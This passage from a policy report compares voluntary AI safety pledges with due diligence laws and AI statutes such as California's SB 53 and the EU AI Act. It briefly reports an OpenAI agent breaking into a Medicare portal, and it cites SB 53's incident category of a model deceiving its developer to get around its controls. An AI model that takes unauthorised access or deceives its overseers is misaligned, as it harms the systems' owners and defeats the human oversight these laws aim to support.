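2. For each company and indicator they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
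3. Two of them scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul Commitments, and they averaged about 63%. Since the Seoul signatories affirmed the same eight practices, that average also roughly measures how well the ten had documented those practices by the end of 2024.

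Scores for individual commitments varied widely. Labelling AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92%, but half the companies passed without doing anything because they made no models that produce them. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34%. Security for model weights scored lowest, at 17%, with eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this commitment in one place, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

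Wang and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of their method, which is that they scored what companies disclosed, and companies had mostly not promised to disclose it. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. Secrecy about security is sometimes sensible, so the 17% probably understates how well companies protect their weights. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests the others could have disclosed a little more without helping thieves.

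The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, but these larger developers may have published more even without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within six months of a pledge, what they did for each commitment, and especially what they would not have done without the pledge. The Seoul Commitments, made in May 2024, have no such requirement.

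### Scores since then

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but the index includes the evidence for its grades.

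For the Seoul Commitments, the index records whether companies have published their frameworks and whether they have put them into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. For Anthropic, the institute cites the company's own survey answer as the basis, and after two years such self-reports are often the best available evidence that a signatory follows its framework.

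Two of the nine companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the Seoul commitments. Their grades on safety frameworks matched those of two companies that did sign. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a D-. Signing without publishing a framework seems to have made no difference to the grade. This is what one would expect from a pledge that nobody enforces, though two pairs of companies prove little.

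Companies have made some progress on sharing information, an area where Wang and colleagues had found only seven taking part in a forum that clearly exchanged information on risks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had done so, but did not say which members or what they had shared.

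### Companies under the older standards

Companies' record under the older standards has a similar weakness. The OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct?* (2026), a chapter in that year's outlook, examines the world's 10,000 largest listed companies, which account for 96% of global stock market value.

| What companies report | Share of companies |
|---|---|
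| A public commitment on at least one issue, such as forced labour or corruption | 69% |
| An explicit commitment to the OECD Guidelines or the Guiding Principles | 32% |
| Human rights criteria for choosing suppliers | 48% |
| Evaluation of suppliers' social risks | 18% |
| A formal grievance mechanism for human rights | 17% |
| A commitment to provide remedy for harm to human rights | 10% |
| Engagement with affected people on human rights | 8% |

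The average company reported 45% of the practices the OECD looked for on policies and management, 25% of those on finding and tracking harm, and around 20% of those on preventing, reducing or remedying it. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann wrote in the outlook's editorial that "implementation is lagging".

The OECD suggests several explanations for the gap between companies' policies and their actions. Companies may start with policies and act on them later, in which case the gap should narrow with time. Policies also cost less to write than to carry out, particularly in long supply chains. Companies may also do more than they report. In one review of 1,000 sustainability reports from the EU, 57% covered human rights risks but fewer than 4% described specific action. The first explanation is the least convincing for the OECD Guidelines, which are fifty years old, although their human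 rights chapter dates only from 2011.

These rates can't be compared directly with the Seoul count. The twenty Seoul signatories each chose to make a specific promise. Most of the 10,000 listed companies never promised to follow either older standard, and only about half have their headquarters in a country that adheres to the OECD Guidelines. The OECD's figures also describe broad conduct in every industry, whereas METR counted one kind of document. The 60% rate for Seoul frameworks and the 17% rate for grievance mechanisms therefore don't show that AI companies are more responsible.

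Company size also matters. Companies with a grievance mechanism for human rights account for 41% of the sample's market value, and those that commit to remedy for 32%. Several Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, are among the largest listed companies in the world, so these higher figures are the fairer standard for them.

In both records, companies document their intentions more readily than their actions. The OECD and Wang and colleagues both drew their data from public disclosures, so neither dataset covers what companies do in private. The OECD also has research on whether particular practices work, which nobody has yet gathered for the AI pledges. Its review of studies suggests that helping suppliers to improve tends to do more for working conditions than codes of conduct, audits and certificates, though the OECD describes the research as limited and fragmented.

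Legislation may explain much of even the 69%. In the United States, 91% of companies have a public commitment on corruption. The OECD says this may reflect a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials and the government's record of enforcing it.

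## Whether voluntary standards turn into law

Lawmakers have drawn on both the older standards and the safety frameworks that AI companies wrote, and have mostly kept to what those voluntary texts already contained. AI statutes have therefore filled only some of the gaps in the AI pledges. They have added deadlines, penalties and incident reports, but very little for people whom AI has harmed.

### Due diligence in national law

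UN negotiators have been working on a binding treaty since 2014, but national parliaments passed binding laws first. France passed its duty of vigilance law in early 2017. Members of parliament had taken up the idea after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a yearly plan to prevent serious harm in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order a company to comply, and victims can claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

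French courts can also obtain evidence that a National Contact Point (NCP) can't. According to the OECD's *Reporting requirement in social and environmental due diligence legislation* (2026), Paris judges have treated detailed supplier lists as confidential, but not audit reports on working conditions or the minutes of internal meetings.

Germany tried a voluntary approach first. Its 2016 action plan for the Guiding Principles aimed to have half of all companies with more than 500 employees carrying out due diligence by 2020. A government survey found that only 13% to 17% were doing enough. Parliament passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021, and it took effect in January 2023. A federal office can fine companies, but the act gave victims no new right to damages.

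No government checked the Seoul signatories in a similar way, so a government that wanted to legislate on the German model would have had to rely on METR's count.

Many other countries have chosen lighter laws. The OECD reports that 84% of its members have some regulation on environmental or social due diligence, but these laws vary widely. Under the UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, large companies publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains. The British parliament expected each statement to cost £195, which suggests it did not expect much depth. An estimated 14,400 companies have filed statements under the British, Australian and Canadian slavery laws. The OECD finds that companies reporting under due diligence laws describe their policies and procedures much more readily than their results, partly because the laws give little guidance on how to show that a measure worked.

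### The EU directive and its narrowing

The EU went furthest with its corporate sustainability due diligence directive, adopted in June 2024, which cites both the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines as its basis. The directive required large companies to find and deal with harm to people and the environment, accept complaints, and remedy the harm they cause. It let national supervisors fine companies and let victims sue them under an EU-wide liability rule.

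Within a year the EU began to retreat. A directive of 14 April 2025, listed in Fondazione OIC's *Directive (EU) No 2025/794 of 14 April 2025* (2025), postponed the starting dates. Negotiators agreed on a narrower text that December, and it entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026).

| Step | Date | Time since the Guiding Principles (June 2011) |
|---|---|---|
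| France passes its vigilance law | Early 2017 | Nearly 6 years |
| Germany passes its supply chain act | June 2021 | 10 years |
| EU adopts its directive | June 2024 | 13 years |
| EU postpones it | April 2025 | Nearly 14 years |
| EU narrows it | February 2026 | Nearly 15 years |
| Companies must comply with it | July 2029 | 18 years |

The text that the European Union adopted in February 2026 makes several large cuts:

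- It covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The old limits were 1,000 employees and €450 million.
- Companies begin with information that is reasonably available to them, and look closely only where harm is most likely and most severe.
- They have to reassess their measures every five years, or sooner if something important changes. Under the 2024 text it was every year.
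- Fines can't exceed 3% of worldwide turnover.
- The common liability rule is gone.

The first change leaves out about 70% of the companies previously covered. SOMO counted 2,907 companies that remain covered, belonging to 1,447 corporate groups, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The last change matters most for remedy. A victim is now entitled to full compensation only where national law makes the company liable. EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal* (2025), from an association of specialists in cross-border law, describes two further losses. Member states no longer have to let trade unions and campaign groups sue on behalf of victims. They also no longer have to apply their own liability rules when foreign law would otherwise govern the claim, as it often does when the injury happened abroad. A garment worker in Bangladesh might therefore have no claim now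 where the 2024 text would have given her one.

The EU's stated reasons for the cuts were that an official report on European competitiveness had called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden" and that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers. Member states can still keep their own liability rules, but a victim's chances of a remedy will now depend on the country, as they do with NCPs.

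The adopted text does not require the Commission to reconsider a common liability rule later, although EAPIL also reported such a requirement. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) says that the EU removed the requirement to review the liability rules. The question could still come up in the general review in 2031, which will look at whether national enforcement protects the people affected.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) still requires companies to run a complaints procedure and remedy the harm they cause, and supervisors can still investigate them. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OECD Watch highlights remaining opportunities to align the EU CSDDD* reports that OECD Watch finds the directive covers fewer companies, harms and business relationships than the OECD Guidelines.

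The narrower directive will have little effect on AI. It covers a non-EU company if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. This includes the largest American technology groups but not a developer of Mistral's size. The directive covers how a company's products are distributed but not how customers use them. A developer that sold a monitoring system to a union-busting employer, as in the OECD's hypothetical example, would probably have no duty under the directive to look into the buyer.

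Member states can't easily make up for this, because the new text bars them from adding stricter general duties or regulating due diligence across a whole sector. They may still regulate specific products, services or situations, and the preamble mentions emerging risks as a reason to do so. They could probably pass a due diligence law for AI hiring tools, but probably not one for the whole AI industry.

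### California's use of the safety frameworks

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a voluntary AI practice becoming law, because the legislature acknowledged the existing practice in its findings. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made it an "industry best practice" to write and publish safety frameworks, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This reasoning resembles Germany's, though California did not conduct a survey first.

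The findings don't mention Seoul or Hiroshima, and the legislature credited the companies, not the Seoul Commitments. The commitments may still have contributed indirectly, since nine of the twelve published frameworks came after the Seoul summit.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, sixteen months after Seoul. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that covers its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. Most of this resembles the eight Seoul paragraphs, with three important additions:

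- The developer has to comply with its own framework.
- It may not make materially false statements about whether it does, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.
- The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

A company that gives a false answer to the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire can at worst be taken off a web page, but the same false claim could lead to a court case in California.

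The law also has a provision close to the "evolve" clause in the Seoul Commitments. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the framework does not have to include a promise to stop. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and this provision did not prevent the change.

Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a working group, whose recommendations SB 53 carried out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators then weakened the bill to meet opponents' objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported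 the bill, while several business associations opposed it or asked for changes.

The incident rules show what was lost in the last concession. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without injuring anybody, and there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI, so the company probably did not have to report the break-in under this law.

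Members of the public can also report critical incidents, but the office "may" review their reports, whereas it "shall" review those from developers. Each new model's transparency report must also include a way for people to contact the developer. Neither provision entitles anyone to an answer. A person whose deepfaked image is circulating would not have a reportable incident, because the law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

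Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as deliberately starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. That is a sensible way to start when legislators can't observe how a technology works. However, the supply-chain section of Britain's Modern Slavery Act also began with transparency, and eleven years later it still requires little more than a statement from companies.

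Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators in New York followed with the RAISE Act, and those in Illinois with SB 315. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 and said it built on California's framework. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations.

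### The EU's code of practice

The pledges influenced the EU's AI Act less than its timing suggests. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on the duties for the most advanced general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Article 55 requires developers of those models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties resemble parts of the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 had published a few weeks earlier with the EU's support, but the Act doesn't cite the Code as their source.

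The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies covered by Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool for complying with part of the Act. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may shape expectations outside Europe.

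The chapter itself is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and it looks a lot like a stricter version of the Seoul Commitments. Signatories write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide in advance what they will accept. They go on developing or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria, which is close to the promise in paragraph IV. The chapter also names four risks that every signatory has to examine:

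1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
2. Loss of control
3. Cyberattacks
4. Harmful manipulation

A Seoul signatory can leave any of these out. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with exceptions such as when a company can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed.

It is uncertain how much of this came from Seoul. The AI Act tells the Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account in such codes, without naming any. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul pledge, chaired one of the drafting groups. This makes influence likely, but the similarity does not prove it.

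The code requires less publication than the pledge. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it in June 2026. That can be consistent with the code, and the public may now know less about a company than its regulator does.

### Who can complain under the AI Act

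Businesses that build products on another company's model have the strongest right to complain under the AI Act. Article 89 lets them complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the business's reasons.

Everyone else has Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. These authorities mainly deal with AI systems in use, and only the Commission enforces the duties of model developers.

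Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring tool that a software firm built on a large developer's model, and the tool wrongly turns down a customer. The software firm can formally complain to the developer's regulator. The customer can complain about the tool to the national authority and, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, can use Article 86 to ask the bank to explain the part AI played in the decision. That would meet Lucy Purdon's concern about hidden algorithms. But to get compensation, the customer has to go to court under some other law.

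One such law is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers new products from 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help the bank's customer, because missing out on a loan is not one of these harms.

### What each law supplies

| Law | Public framework or plan | Incident reports | Outside audit | Penalty | Complaint right | Compensation |
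|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French vigilance law | Yes, yearly | No | No | Periodic fines for ignoring a court order | To the company; to a court | Yes, through the courts |
| German supply chain act | Yearly report, which the government has moved to drop | No | No | Up to 2% of turnover | To the company; to a federal office | No new claim |
| EU due diligence directive, as narrowed | Yes, yearly statement | No | No | Up to 3% of turnover | To the company; to a national supervisor | Only where national law makes the company liable |
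| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary, where needed | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | To the AI Office for downstream businesses; to a national authority for others | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, within 15 days | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Public can report incidents, with no right to a review | No |

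New York's row would look much like California's, with a shorter deadline and a higher maximum fine.

Supporters of the pledges can point to how quickly laws followed. California legislated sixteen months after the Seoul pledges, while France did so nearly six years after the Guiding Principles and about four decades after the first OECD Guidelines. South Korea also passed an AI law within a year of the Seoul pledges. Bengio and colleagues describe it as introducing disclosure, labelling and testing before release.

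Part of the speed comes from how little the laws required. SB 53 requires a handful of companies to publish and follow documents that most of them already had, while the French and German laws require hundreds of companies to examine suppliers they may never have visited. SB 1047 would have required more, but the governor vetoed it.

Critics reply that only disclosure and reporting became binding. The table supports them on compensation, which neither AI law provides, but less so on the rest. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks as well as publish them, signatories of the EU code accept a stopping rule and outside testing, and both laws carry penalties. Statutes have therefore added much of the checking that the pledges lacked, but very little of the remedy.

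The laws based on the older standards did better on remedy, since all three require a channel for complaints. The most likely reason is that the Guiding Principles devote a pillar to remedy, so the drafters had a model to follow. If so, adding a complaints channel to the AI pledges now would make it easier for a later law to include one. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only five laws, and AI legislators may have left out remedy because they were thinking about catastrophes. Even with the Guiding Principles to draw on, German legislators created no new claim for damages, and the EU removed the one it had created.

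Germany's government wants to drop the yearly public report on due diligence but keep the due diligence itself, and expects this to save companies about €4.1 million a year, or roughly €5,000 a report. California's SB 53 takes the opposite approach, requiring developers to report publicly on their work but largely leaving its quality to them. OECD Watch's *Statement on the third meeting of the OECD's Inclusive Platform* (2026) calls on governments to pass binding laws that put remedy and the involvement of affected people first, which neither the German plan nor SB 53 does.

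Voluntary pledges have so far gone further than American law on outside audits, at least in California. Legislators there removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and a year later six of the largest AI companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord.
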